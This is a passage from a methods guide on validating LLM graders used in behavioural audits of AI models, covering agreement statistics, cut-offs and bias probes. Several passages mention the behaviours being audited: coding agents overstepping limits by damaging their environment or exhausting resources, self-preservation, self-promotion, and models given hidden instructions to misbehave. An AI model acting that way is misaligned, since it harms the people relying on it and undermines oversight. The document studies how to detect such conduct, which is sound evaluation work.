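How much a stronger model improves grading depends on how much the prompt leaves for the model to work out. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded every set three times, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers, for 3,456 grades in all.

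With the full marking guidance, the choice of grading model hardly affected the scores. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders explained 0.2%. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave nearly the same marks. The ICC was 0.913 between the two cheapest graders and 0.813 between the two most expensive.

Lin then removed parts of the guidance for twelve of the questions. When Lin removed the criteria and levels but kept the official answer, the six cheaper graders agreed as well as before (an ICC of 0.888, against 0.880 with the full guidance). When Lin also removed the official answer, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Grading remained reliable on a mathematics question, where the models could work out the answer themselves.

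The title is a little misleading, because Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, and that answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect. The last test did not include the stronger models, so it can't show whether they would have done better. There is a hint that they might have, because GPT-5.6 Luna's grades without the official answer were closer to the full-guidance grades at high reasoning effort than at low effort.

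Most behavioural audits have criteria but no official answer, and Lin did not test this case by keeping the criteria and removing only the answer. The nearest case is the essays, for which the examination boards publish no official answers. On every essay, even the one with 26 defined score levels, the six writers' grades differed by no more than 4% of full marks. Either the essays were about equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart. We can't tell which from this study, because no human marker scored the essays.

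The choice of model seems to matter more when the right score is less obvious. In Li and colleagues' experiment, agreement with people on the 0-to-5 scale ranged from 0.596 for a small Mistral model to 0.816 for GPT-4o. These models are older than Lin's and differ more in ability, so the two results don't contradict each other.

An auditor can sometimes give the grader a substitute for the answer key. To detect lies about completed work, for example, the auditor can provide a log of what the model did for the grader to compare with its claims. A log doesn't help the grader judge whether a reply states an opinion, so anchor examples are the closest substitute in that case, though there is little evidence about how much they help.

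Gupta and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They gave models hidden instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways, then checked whether Bloom scored them higher than the same models without the instructions. The grader could not see the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours, and adding example transcripts made no noticeable difference. The exception was self-promotion, which the model showed about as often without the instructions. The examples also influenced how Bloom wrote its test scenarios, so these results are weak evidence about the grader alone.

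An auditor can easily copy Lin's check of grading a blank answer sheet and the official answers. The blank sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. In the invented audit, the auditor could add a few replies that plainly state an opinion and a few plain refusals. A grader that gets these wrong is unusable, but one that gets them right may still get borderline cases wrong.

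### Reasons before scores

A language model writes its output in order, so a written reason can influence the score only if it comes first. This is a good argument for asking for the reason before the score, but none of these experiments compares the two orders directly. The closest evidence is about how much a model reasons before it answers.

In Lin's study, more reasoning effort changed the average mark by at most 0.6% of full marks when the grader had the full guidance. Repeated grades also became more consistent. When GPT-5.6 Luna regraded the same answer, the standard deviation of its marks was 8% of full marks at low effort and 3.8% at high effort. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found in Bloom that GPT-5's scores for the same transcript varied more without extended reasoning.

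Averaging the scores of several graders also makes them steadier, though it can't remove errors that the graders share. *Improving Evaluation Realism* averaged the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lin found little benefit beyond two graders, with an average ICC of 0.923 for panels of two and 0.922 for all six. The worst pair had an ICC of 0.869, so a larger panel mainly protects against choosing a poor pair.

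Written reasons also let the auditor find mistakes quickly, especially when they cite a particular message, as Petri's do. However, a model can write a plausible reason for a score that something else caused, so the reasons aren't proof of how it reached the score. The auditor should hide the reasons from human annotators until they have finished labelling.

### Turning scores into a finding

A score from 1 to 10 doesn't establish whether a model showed the behaviour. An auditor can report an average, as *Improving Evaluation Realism* did for its Petri scores, or choose a cut-off and report a percentage, as Gupta and colleagues did with Bloom.

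To compute the average, the researchers first converted each score x to (x − 1)/9, so that 1 became 0 and 10 became 1. An average of 0.1 could mean that one transcript in ten showed extreme behaviour and the rest showed none, or that nearly every transcript scored 2. In the first case the model has an occasional serious fault, but the scores in the second could come from a faultless model and a grader that scores slightly too high. Anthropic warned at Petri's launch that reducing behaviour to numbers loses information, and said that the most valuable uses combined scores with careful reading of the transcripts.

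Bloom starts with a description of one behaviour. One model writes scenarios that might bring it out, another acts them out with the model under test, and a grader scores each resulting transcript. For their published comparisons of 16 models, Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. They used Claude Opus 4.1 as the grader and a cut-off of 7. Meridian Labs now offers a version called Petri Bloom, which runs the generated scenarios through Petri's auditor.

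The percentage of transcripts scoring at or above a cut-off is easier to understand than an average score, but it depends on the cut-off. Suppose that two models each produce 100 transcripts. Model A gets 12 scores of 7 or more and 4 of exactly 6, while model B gets 10 scores of 7 or more and 12 of exactly 6. Model A looks worse at a cut-off of 7, by 12% to 10%, but model B looks worse at a cut-off of 6, by 22% to 16%. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the cut-off before seeing the results and also reporting the percentages at neighbouring cut-offs. If the ranking changes between them, the audit hasn't shown which model is worse.

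The invented audit doesn't need a cut-off, because its grader answers yes, no or unclear. The auditor must still decide in advance what to do with the unclear replies. If 8% of the labels are yes and 3% are unclear, the rate is between 8% and 11%. Two people can label the unclear replies to narrow the range.

### What 40 labelled transcripts can show

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours. They compared the 11 candidate graders with the human scores using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two scorers rank the same items. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

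The 95% interval for a correlation r from n transcripts can be approximated by converting r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(1.06/(n − 3)), and converting the two ends back. For Opus 4.1, with r = 0.86 and n = 40, the interval runs from 0.74 to 0.93, and for Sonnet 4.5 it runs from 0.57 to 0.86. The intervals overlap, so Opus 4.1's lead could be partly luck. Since it was also the best of 11 candidates, its true correlation is probably a little lower than 0.86. Four times as many transcripts would have narrowed its interval to about 0.81 to 0.90.

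Even a correlation at the bottom of the current interval would mean that the grader ranks transcripts much as people do. But a rank correlation does not measure whether the scores are too high or too low. A grader that scored every transcript two points too high would still rank them perfectly, but it would turn each true 5 into a 7, which counts as a positive finding.

Gupta and colleagues sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. The researchers argue that agreement in these groups matters most for a tool that uses cut-offs. That's true if few transcripts score in the middle, but if many do, an audit's finding depends on telling a 6 from a 7, where agreement was weaker.

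They also read the few cases in which one side scored a transcript low and the other high, and found no systematic error. Causes of disagreement included technical jargon and different readings of borderline behaviour. With so few cases, they could easily have missed a pattern, particularly one confined to a single behaviour.

The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so each behaviour had only three or four transcripts on average. The check supports Opus 4.1 as a general-purpose grader, but provides almost no evidence of how well it scores any particular behaviour, such as self-preservation. An auditor who cares about one behaviour would learn more from 40 transcripts of that behaviour, including many close to the cut-off.

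## Measuring agreement among annotators and with the grader

Two scorers' labels can agree almost perfectly by one measure and little better than chance by another. The right measure depends on the kind of score and how rare the behaviour is.

### Yes/no labels

Percent agreement is the percentage of items to which two scorers give the same label. Researchers traditionally measured reliability this way, as McHugh (2012) notes in *Interrater reliability*, but the figure means little when what they are looking for is rare. Artstein, a computational linguist, describes a text of over 19,000 tokens, of which about 200 belong to passages where a gene is renamed. If two annotators each marked 200 tokens, with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

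Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the scorers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random but kept their own rate of yes labels. If those rates are p₁ and p₂, Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

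Suppose that two scorers label 200 replies for a common behaviour and another 200 for a rare one.

| | Common behaviour | Rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 80 | 5 |
| Both say no | 90 | 165 |
| Only scorer A says yes | 10 | 15 |
| Only scorer B says yes | 20 | 15 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

For the common behaviour, A says yes to 45% of the replies and B to 50%. Chance agreement is 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.70. For the rare behaviour, both say yes to 10%. Chance agreement is 0.10² + 0.90² = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.17. The scorers each flagged 20 replies and have five flags in common, compared with about two if they had flagged at random.

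Kappa is lower than percent agreement even when labels are evenly split. If both scorers say yes half the time, kappa is 2Pₒ − 1, where Pₒ is the observed agreement, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of what happens when one category dominates. If the labels were yes/no, those figures imply chance agreement of 51%, which is about what evenly split labels would give.

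Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a simpler form for two scorers and yes/no labels, α = 1 − (n − 1)d/(n₀n₁), where d is the number of items the scorers disagree on, n is the total number of labels, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of no and yes labels. With 400 labels and 30 disagreements, alpha is 1 − (399 × 30)/(210 × 190) = 0.70 for the common behaviour and 1 − (399 × 30)/(360 × 40) = 0.17 for the rare one.

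Alpha and kappa match here, so the choice between them hardly matters when two people label every item. Alpha is more useful when there are three or more scorers or when some have skipped items. It also pools everyone's labels to estimate chance agreement, whereas kappa uses each scorer's own rate, so the two diverge when one scorer says yes much more often than another. In Piot and colleagues' hate-speech study, the human annotators' alpha and average kappa were equal to three decimal places. The three models' alpha was between −0.03 and 0.05, well below their average kappa, because they differed widely in how many posts they called hateful. An auditor whose main result is a rate should investigate such a gap.

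### When the behaviour is rare

Researchers have long disputed whether a low kappa, such as the 0.17 here, is an artefact or a warning. Part of the drop comes from how rare the behaviour is, not from the scorers' skill. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of true cases (their sensitivity), wrongly flag 5% of the rest (their false positive rate), and make their mistakes independently. If half of the replies show the behaviour, the annotators agree on 86% of replies and kappa is 0.72. If only 5% show it, they agree on 90%, but kappa falls to 0.41.

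The yes labels have nevertheless become less trustworthy. About 95% of an annotator's yes labels are correct at 50% prevalence, but only 49% are at 5% prevalence, because the false alarms now come from a much larger pool of replies without the behaviour. The fall in kappa reflects this loss of reliability, which matters to anyone who plans to use the yes labels.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) is a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits. Kappa between its grader, Gemini 3 Flash, and human annotators was 0.85 for violations involving file reading, 0.37 for instruction following, −0.01 for damage to the agent's environment, and −0.02 for exhausting its resources. The researchers attribute the low values to the "prevalence paradox", in which a few disagreements about rare cases lower kappa even when raw agreement is high.

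Their arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the grader is reliable. If two scorers each flag a share p of the items and never flag the same one, kappa is −p/(1 − p). Kappa would therefore be about −0.01 if the grader and the annotators each flagged about 1% of cases and never agreed on a flag. Other patterns could produce a similar value, but a result this close to zero gives no reason to think that the grader can find the violations people find. The average of 0.30 across the four behaviours hides both this failure and the grader's success with file reading.

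Researchers also draw opposite conclusions from the same property. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which tested graders on replies to users with signs of psychosis, used kappa because most labels were expected to be negative. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead reported raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, because its human-checked samples were deliberately imbalanced. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) is 2Pₒ − 1 for yes/no labels, so it is 0.70 in both samples above and adds no information beyond percent agreement.

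There is a more serious argument for AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in the early 2000s. AC1 has the same form as kappa but replaces Pₑ with 2π(1 − π), where π is the two scorers' average rate of yes labels. For the common behaviour, AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa. For the rare behaviour, it is (0.85 − 0.18)/0.82 = 0.82.

Gwet argues that people don't guess on every item. Most of the 165 replies that both scorers labelled no were probably easy, so treating their agreement as possible luck is too harsh. AC1 instead assumes that chance agreement happens only on items where at least one scorer guesses at random. Nobody can observe how many such items there are, so Gwet estimates their share as 4π(1 − π), which is 36% for the rare behaviour. Random guessing produces agreement half the time, which gives the 18% in the formula. Xie (2013) similarly argues that AC1 is the better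 choice for labels without an order. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, applies both measures to diagnoses of personality disorder, citing kappa's well-documented statistical problems.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is also the rate at which two independent scorers would *disagree*. At a fixed level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as a behaviour gets rarer, even though high agreement is then easier to reach. Two scorers who each flag a random 10% of replies have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78, slightly below the 0.82 in the example. In Vach and Gerke's most extreme case, each scorer says yes to 90% of items and they agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

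A grader may well flag the wrong replies, and AC1 can't reliably reveal this. For human annotators, a defender of AC1 can fairly argue that nobody flags replies at random, and that a model in which people guess only on hard items is closer to how they work. Vach and Gerke accept that AC1 might have a role of its own, with its own scale for interpreting the values.

For a behavioural audit, I would treat 0.17 as a warning and look for its cause. The simplest check is to calculate agreement separately for yes and no, as *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* planned to do for ratings of journal policies. Agreement on yes is twice the number of replies both scorers labelled yes, divided by the total number of yes labels they gave. For the rare behaviour this is 10/40, or 25%, while agreement on no is 330/360, or 92%. For the common behaviour the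 two figures are 84% and 86%. The scorers of the rare behaviour can recognise an ordinary reply, but they mostly disagree about which replies are bad.

If both scorers say no to everything, Pₑ is 1 and kappa is undefined, because it is 0 divided by 0. The same problem arose in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), where both annotators gave the top score to every item on one of the scales. An audit that finds no cases can report 100% agreement without having tested whether either scorer would recognise one.

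### How precise the figures are

The standard error of kappa is approximately √[Pₒ(1 − Pₒ)/n] / (1 − Pₑ), where n is the number of items. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. With 200 replies, the margin is 0.10 for the common behaviour, giving an interval from 0.60 to 0.80, and 0.27 for the rare one, giving an interval from −0.11 to 0.44. The rare-behaviour result is therefore consistent with both chance agreement and moderate agreement.

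Reducing its margin to 0.10 would take about 1,500 replies, or 50 hours of combined work for two people who spend a minute on each. The formula also treats replies as independent, so the true margin would probably be wider if the 200 replies came from 20 prompts asked ten times each.

### Scores on a scale

On a severity scale, confusing a 4 with a 5 is a smaller mistake than confusing a 1 with a 5, but ordinary kappa counts both as complete disagreement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which makes it suitable for ordered categories. On a five-point scale, two scorers who are one point apart get 75% credit with linear weights and 94% with quadratic weights, according to MedCalc, which makes statistical software. A report has to name its weights because they change the kappa value. For one measure in *From Judgments to Issues*, weighted kappa was 0.91 with linear weights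 and 0.85 with quadratic ones.

Alpha can handle ordered scores too. In Krippendorff's example with four observers, twelve items and a few missing labels, alpha is 0.74 if the labels 1 to 5 are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

The intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical scores, is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms and urge researchers to say which they used. The forms differ, among other things, in whether they measure the reliability of a single scorer or of a panel's average. On the 0-to-5 scale, Li and colleagues' panel of 12 people had an ICC of 0.957. If that figure describes the panel's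 average, as it seems to, the ICC for one person would be only about 0.65.

The ICC also depends on how much the items vary, much as kappa depends on prevalence. In the same study, the average gap between the models' and people's scores was 8.5% of the scale for MT-Bench's open-ended questions and 10.2% for a test of sentence similarity. Yet the ICC was 0.517 for MT-Bench and 0.905 for sentence similarity. The MT-Bench answers probably differed less in quality, so even small scoring errors were large relative to the differences between them. Three of the six subjects also had an ICC below 0.6, which the pooled figure does not show.

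Rank correlations, such as the Spearman correlation that Gupta and colleagues used to check Bloom's graders, are unaffected by a constant shift in the scores. Kendall's rank correlation is based on how many pairs of items both scorers order the same way. Either is suitable if an auditor wants to pick out the worst transcripts for reading, but not if the audit counts how many pass a threshold. If a grader adds exactly two points to every human score on a ten-point scale, it ranks the transcripts just as the humans do, but more of them may pass.

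| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Grader's score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Transcripts | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The rank correlation and the Pearson correlation are both 1. But people scored 9 of the 100 transcripts at 7 or more, and the grader scored 25 that high, so using the grader nearly triples the reported rate.

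The ICC can reveal this error if the auditor calculates it in two ways. The consistency form ignores a constant difference between scorers and is 1 here, while the absolute-agreement form counts it and is 0.68. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend looking for such a gap as a sign of systematic bias. Comparing the average scores, or the shares above the threshold, is easier still.

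A grader may also rank whole models correctly while mislabelling many of their replies. Piot and colleagues simulated hate-speech classifiers by randomly flipping varying shares of the human labels, then ranked the classifiers once against the human labels and once against a model's labels. Labels from Mistral's Nemo model had a kappa of only about 0.3 with the human majority, yet the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of about 0.95. This test is easy for the graders, because random flips don't systematically coincide with a grader's own mistakes, as the mistakes of real systems might. Even so, labels from another model nearly reversed the ranking on one dataset, with a correlation of −0.75.

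### The customary cut-offs

Most papers describe kappa values using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement is slight for values up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but recommended them as a useful guide.

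McHugh later proposed a stricter scale than Landis and Koch's. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, interpreted its results by both. A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" to Landis and Koch but "moderate" to McHugh, and a kappa of 0.50 is "moderate" to Landis and Koch but "weak" to McHugh. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025) cites McHugh for an "industry standard" of 0.60 for strong agreement, but McHugh's scale starts "strong" at 0.80.

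Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis, the systematic coding of newspapers, broadcasts and other texts. He usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. These cut-offs were meant for judging whether data are reliable enough to use, not whether a machine can replace a person.

None of these numbers can justify replacing an annotator, because they don't show the direction of the errors. Suppose that scorer A in the worked example is a person and scorer B is a grader. For the common behaviour, kappa is a "substantial" 0.70, but the grader reports a rate of 50% and the person reports 45%. For the rare behaviour, kappa is only "slight", but both report 10%. An auditor who chose the grader with the higher kappa would therefore choose the one whose reported rate is further from the person's.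 The matching 10% rates are also weak evidence for the grader, because the two scorers mostly flagged different replies and their rates might not match on another sample.

A grader that passes an agreement cut-off on one set of items may fail it on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. In the psychosis study, the graders' kappa with the human consensus averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across individual graders and criteria.

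### Human agreement as the yardstick

As the *Poli-Bias* figures showed, a grader's kappa with human annotators has to be compared with the annotators' kappa with one another. In Piot and colleagues' study, Nemo's kappa with each annotator was between 0.28 and 0.30 on a Spanish dataset and 0.31 or 0.32 on an English one. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.77 to 0.80 on the Spanish posts but only 0.51 on the English ones. Nemo therefore fell short of a human annotator by about 0.5 in Spanish and 0.2 in English, a difference that a fixed cut-off for kappa would hide.

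The grader should also be compared with each annotator separately, because its agreement with the reference labels is not comparable to the annotators' agreement with each other. Suppose half of the replies show a behaviour, and two annotators and a grader each mislabel a random 10%. Any two of the three will agree on 82% of replies, with a kappa of 0.64. But if the annotators settle their disagreements so well that the reference labels are perfect, the grader's kappa with those labels is 0.80. An auditor who compared 0.80 with 0.64 would wrongly conclude that the grader was better than a person.

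Noise in the human ratings can't always explain a grader's poor result. On MT-Bench, Li and colleagues' human panel had an ICC of 0.899, so a second panel of 12 similar people would probably have given nearly the same average scores. The models' average scores agreed far less closely with the panel's.

Low human agreement also sets a low standard for the grader. If two careless annotators have a kappa of 0.30, matching their kappa shows only that the grader is no worse than they are. The auditor should then re-examine the rubric or the annotators before judging the grader. Even a good result describes agreement only on a sample, and another sample could give a worse one.

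### What to report

No single coefficient covers all of this. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa for each pair of graders, and raw agreement together, because labels in safety tests are often lopsided. For an audit with two annotators and one grader, the minimum is:

- Agreement between the two annotators, from before they discussed any item. For yes/no labels, this means percent agreement, kappa or alpha, and separate agreement on yes and on no. For numerical scores, it means an ICC with its form stated, alongside the average difference between the scorers.
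- The grader's agreement with each annotator, using the same measures on the same items. Agreement with the settled labels can go alongside these figures but shouldn't replace them.
- The table of counts behind those figures, with people's labels against the grader's, for the whole sample and for every group that the audit compares. In the invented audit, that means one table for replies to left-leaning prompts and another for replies to right-leaning prompts, because the grader may make different mistakes on each.
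- A 95% interval for every coefficient, and for the gap between human-human and grader-human agreement. The auditor can estimate the latter by redrawing the sample of items at random, with replacement, a few thousand times and recalculating the gap each time.
- The grader's agreement with itself when it scores the same items again with the same prompt and settings. Poor self-agreement is a reason to distrust any single run, though *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found severe bias even in graders that repeated themselves almost perfectly.

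## Finding the grader's systematic errors

Disagreement with human labels shows that a grader may be wrong, but not why. To find the cause, an auditor can change something that shouldn't affect the score, such as the order of two replies, and grade the same items again. Most of these probes need no human labels, but they do need a baseline, because a grader's scores can change even when its instructions don't.

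### Repeating the run

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness from a grader's output, but small differences in how a provider's computers process a request can still change the output. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), seven graders each scored the same items twice at temperature 0. The two scores were identical for 64% to 98% of items, depending on the grader and the test.

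Yes/no verdicts can be much steadier. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four graders check 320 texts from simulated human-resources tools against lists of yes/no questions, with 90 runs per text. On average, a grader gave the same verdict in over 99% of runs.

The written reasons varied far more. Shergadwala extracted the number, quotation or claim that each reason relied on, grouped the near-identical ones, and measured the share of runs in the largest group. That share was only 19% for the question of whether a performance review stayed within 200 words, because the graders kept giving different word counts for the same text. It was 96% for whether the review contained at least two project examples, and ranged from 35% to 83% for questions about tone and style.

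A changing reason isn't always a fault. Counts of 185 and 192 both put a text under 200 words, and several different phrases can show that a text is encouraging. But a grader whose count keeps changing hasn't really counted, and it may well be wrong about a text of 199 words. The study didn't measure whether the verdicts were correct, and its graders are now old. Shergadwala's advice to use ordinary code for anything a program can count, and graders for questions of meaning, still seems right.

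In the invented audit, the grader must quote the sentence that decides each case. If it grades the same reply "yes" five times but quotes a different sentence each time, a person should read that reply.

### Swapping the order

A grader that compares two replies may favour the one in a particular position, especially when it can't tell which is better. If the auditor swaps their order, a grader that responds only to content should still choose the same reply.

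*Reliability without Validity* is the largest recent test of this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran 21 graders from nine developers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. These were MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with human preferences), JudgeBench (350 pairs with objectively correct choices) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply). The table shows results for six of the graders. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha between runs of the same prompts, and the last two columns give the share of pairs on which swapping the order of the replies changed the verdict.

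| Grader | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

The two most repeatable graders also had the worst position bias. A grader that always chose the first reply would be perfectly repeatable, so the two results are compatible, although the researchers call them a paradox.

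Position bias here means the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first position wins. The reported values, 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, look too high. If Qwen changes its choice on 18.9% of pairs when the order is swapped, always in favour of the same position, that position wins at most 59.5% of the time, which is a bias of 0.095. Ties may explain the difference. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret, and both graders still do badly on it.

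*Reliability without Validity* also warns against relying on percentage agreement. On MT-Bench, the graders matched the human choice in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Every grader's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below its agreement rate. The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because there are three possible labels. That can't fully explain the gap, since 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78.

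The rest probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie, which the percentages leave out but kappa seems to include. If chance agreement is a third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties counted. An auditor who reports both measures should therefore calculate them on the same items.

A good result on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The researchers turned off or limited the graders' extended reasoning, so some of these models may do better in normal use.

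In the invented audit, the grader sees one reply at a time, so the auditor can't check for order effects by swapping two replies. The grader might still favour whichever label comes first in its instructions, and the auditor can test this by listing "no" before "yes". A grader that compares two replies to paired political prompts needs to be run on each pair in both orders.

### Adding length without content

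Graders may favour long replies because the people who rated their training data did, or because length makes a reply look thorough. Recent measurements of the size of this bias differ. In *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most 0.0103 for all 21 graders.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found a much larger association between an answer's length and its rank. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each ranked all eight answers to every question. After adjustment for which model wrote the answer, doubling its length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the rise was 1.66 to 3.00 places.

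The studies differ in ways that could explain much of this. Ansari and colleagues' graders scored completeness and how easy an answer was to verify, and longer medical answers may really be better on both. Their graders also had to rank eight answers without ties, so a small advantage could move an answer past several close competitors. *Reliability without Validity* used a single comparison prompt and a raw correlation across pairs. If the wordier models were also the weaker ones, a preference for length and a preference for better answers could have cancelled out. Still, a correlation so close to zero is a little surprising, since one would expect at least some of the longer answers to be better.

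Neither measurement came from lengthening an answer without improving it, so neither isolates the bias. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues that comes closer. It paired long medical answers with unrelated questions, and some graders still gave the answers high scores.

A simple way to test the grader for length bias is to pad replies and grade them again. In the invented audit, the auditor could take 200 replies and add a sentence restating the question and a closing offer of more help. The padding contains no opinion, so the share of yes labels shouldn't rise by more than it does between two ordinary runs. This test matters most when the audited models differ in how much they write, because a length bias would then look like a difference in behaviour.

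### Renumbering the scale

A grader may also favour certain numbers regardless of their meaning. Kim and colleagues tested this by reversing the scale, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", without changing the descriptions of each level. They then converted each new score back by subtracting it from 6. On the 1-to-10 scale that Petri and Bloom use, the auditor would subtract from 11.

The effect of reversing the scoring scale is the agreement between two ordinary runs minus the agreement between an ordinary run and a reversed one. On MT-Bench, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in 95.6% of cases when the scale stayed the same but in only 62.3% when it was reversed, a drop of 33.3 points. Kim and colleagues tested 35 combinations of grader and benchmark. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of them, and by more than 2 points in 30. The confidence interval excluded zero in 25 of those 30.

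Comparing these results with ordinary runs changes which graders look robust. On a test of summaries, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 agreed with their reversed scores about equally often, in 80.8% and 81.9% of cases. But Gemma agreed with its ordinary scores 97.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by 16.9 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4, and the rest of GPT-5.4's disagreement came from ordinary instability.

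For most graders, the effect was smallest when they checked a summary's claims against its source, and largest when they judged coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that graders depend less on the numbers when they have something to check against. But in another test, safety was among the most affected capabilities even though its criteria were fairly explicit, which doesn't fit this hypothesis.

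Averaging an ordinary score with one converted from a reversed scale can reduce the bias. Suppose the correct score for a transcript is 6 out of 10, and the grader always writes a number one too high. On the ordinary scale it writes 7, which passes Bloom's cut-off. On the reversed scale the correct number is 5, but the grader writes 6, which converts back to 5. The average of 7 and 5 is 6, the correct score.

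Real errors won't cancel exactly, but averaging improved agreement with individual human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. It also raised accuracy on paired replies in 17 of 21 cases, although only nine gains were clearly above zero. Averaging doubles the amount of grading required.

Kim and colleagues didn't test yes/no verdicts. For the invented audit, the nearest equivalent is to ask whether the reply *avoids* stating a view, which should turn every yes into a no.

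### Cues in the rubric

A grader's verdict can also depend more on the wording of a criterion than on the reply. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues studied this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), using HealthBench, a medical test in which clinicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, grade the replies of four other models, then trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone.

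The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. But a perfect grader could produce the same result, because if hardly any reply meets a demanding criterion, anyone who reads the criterion can predict a fail.

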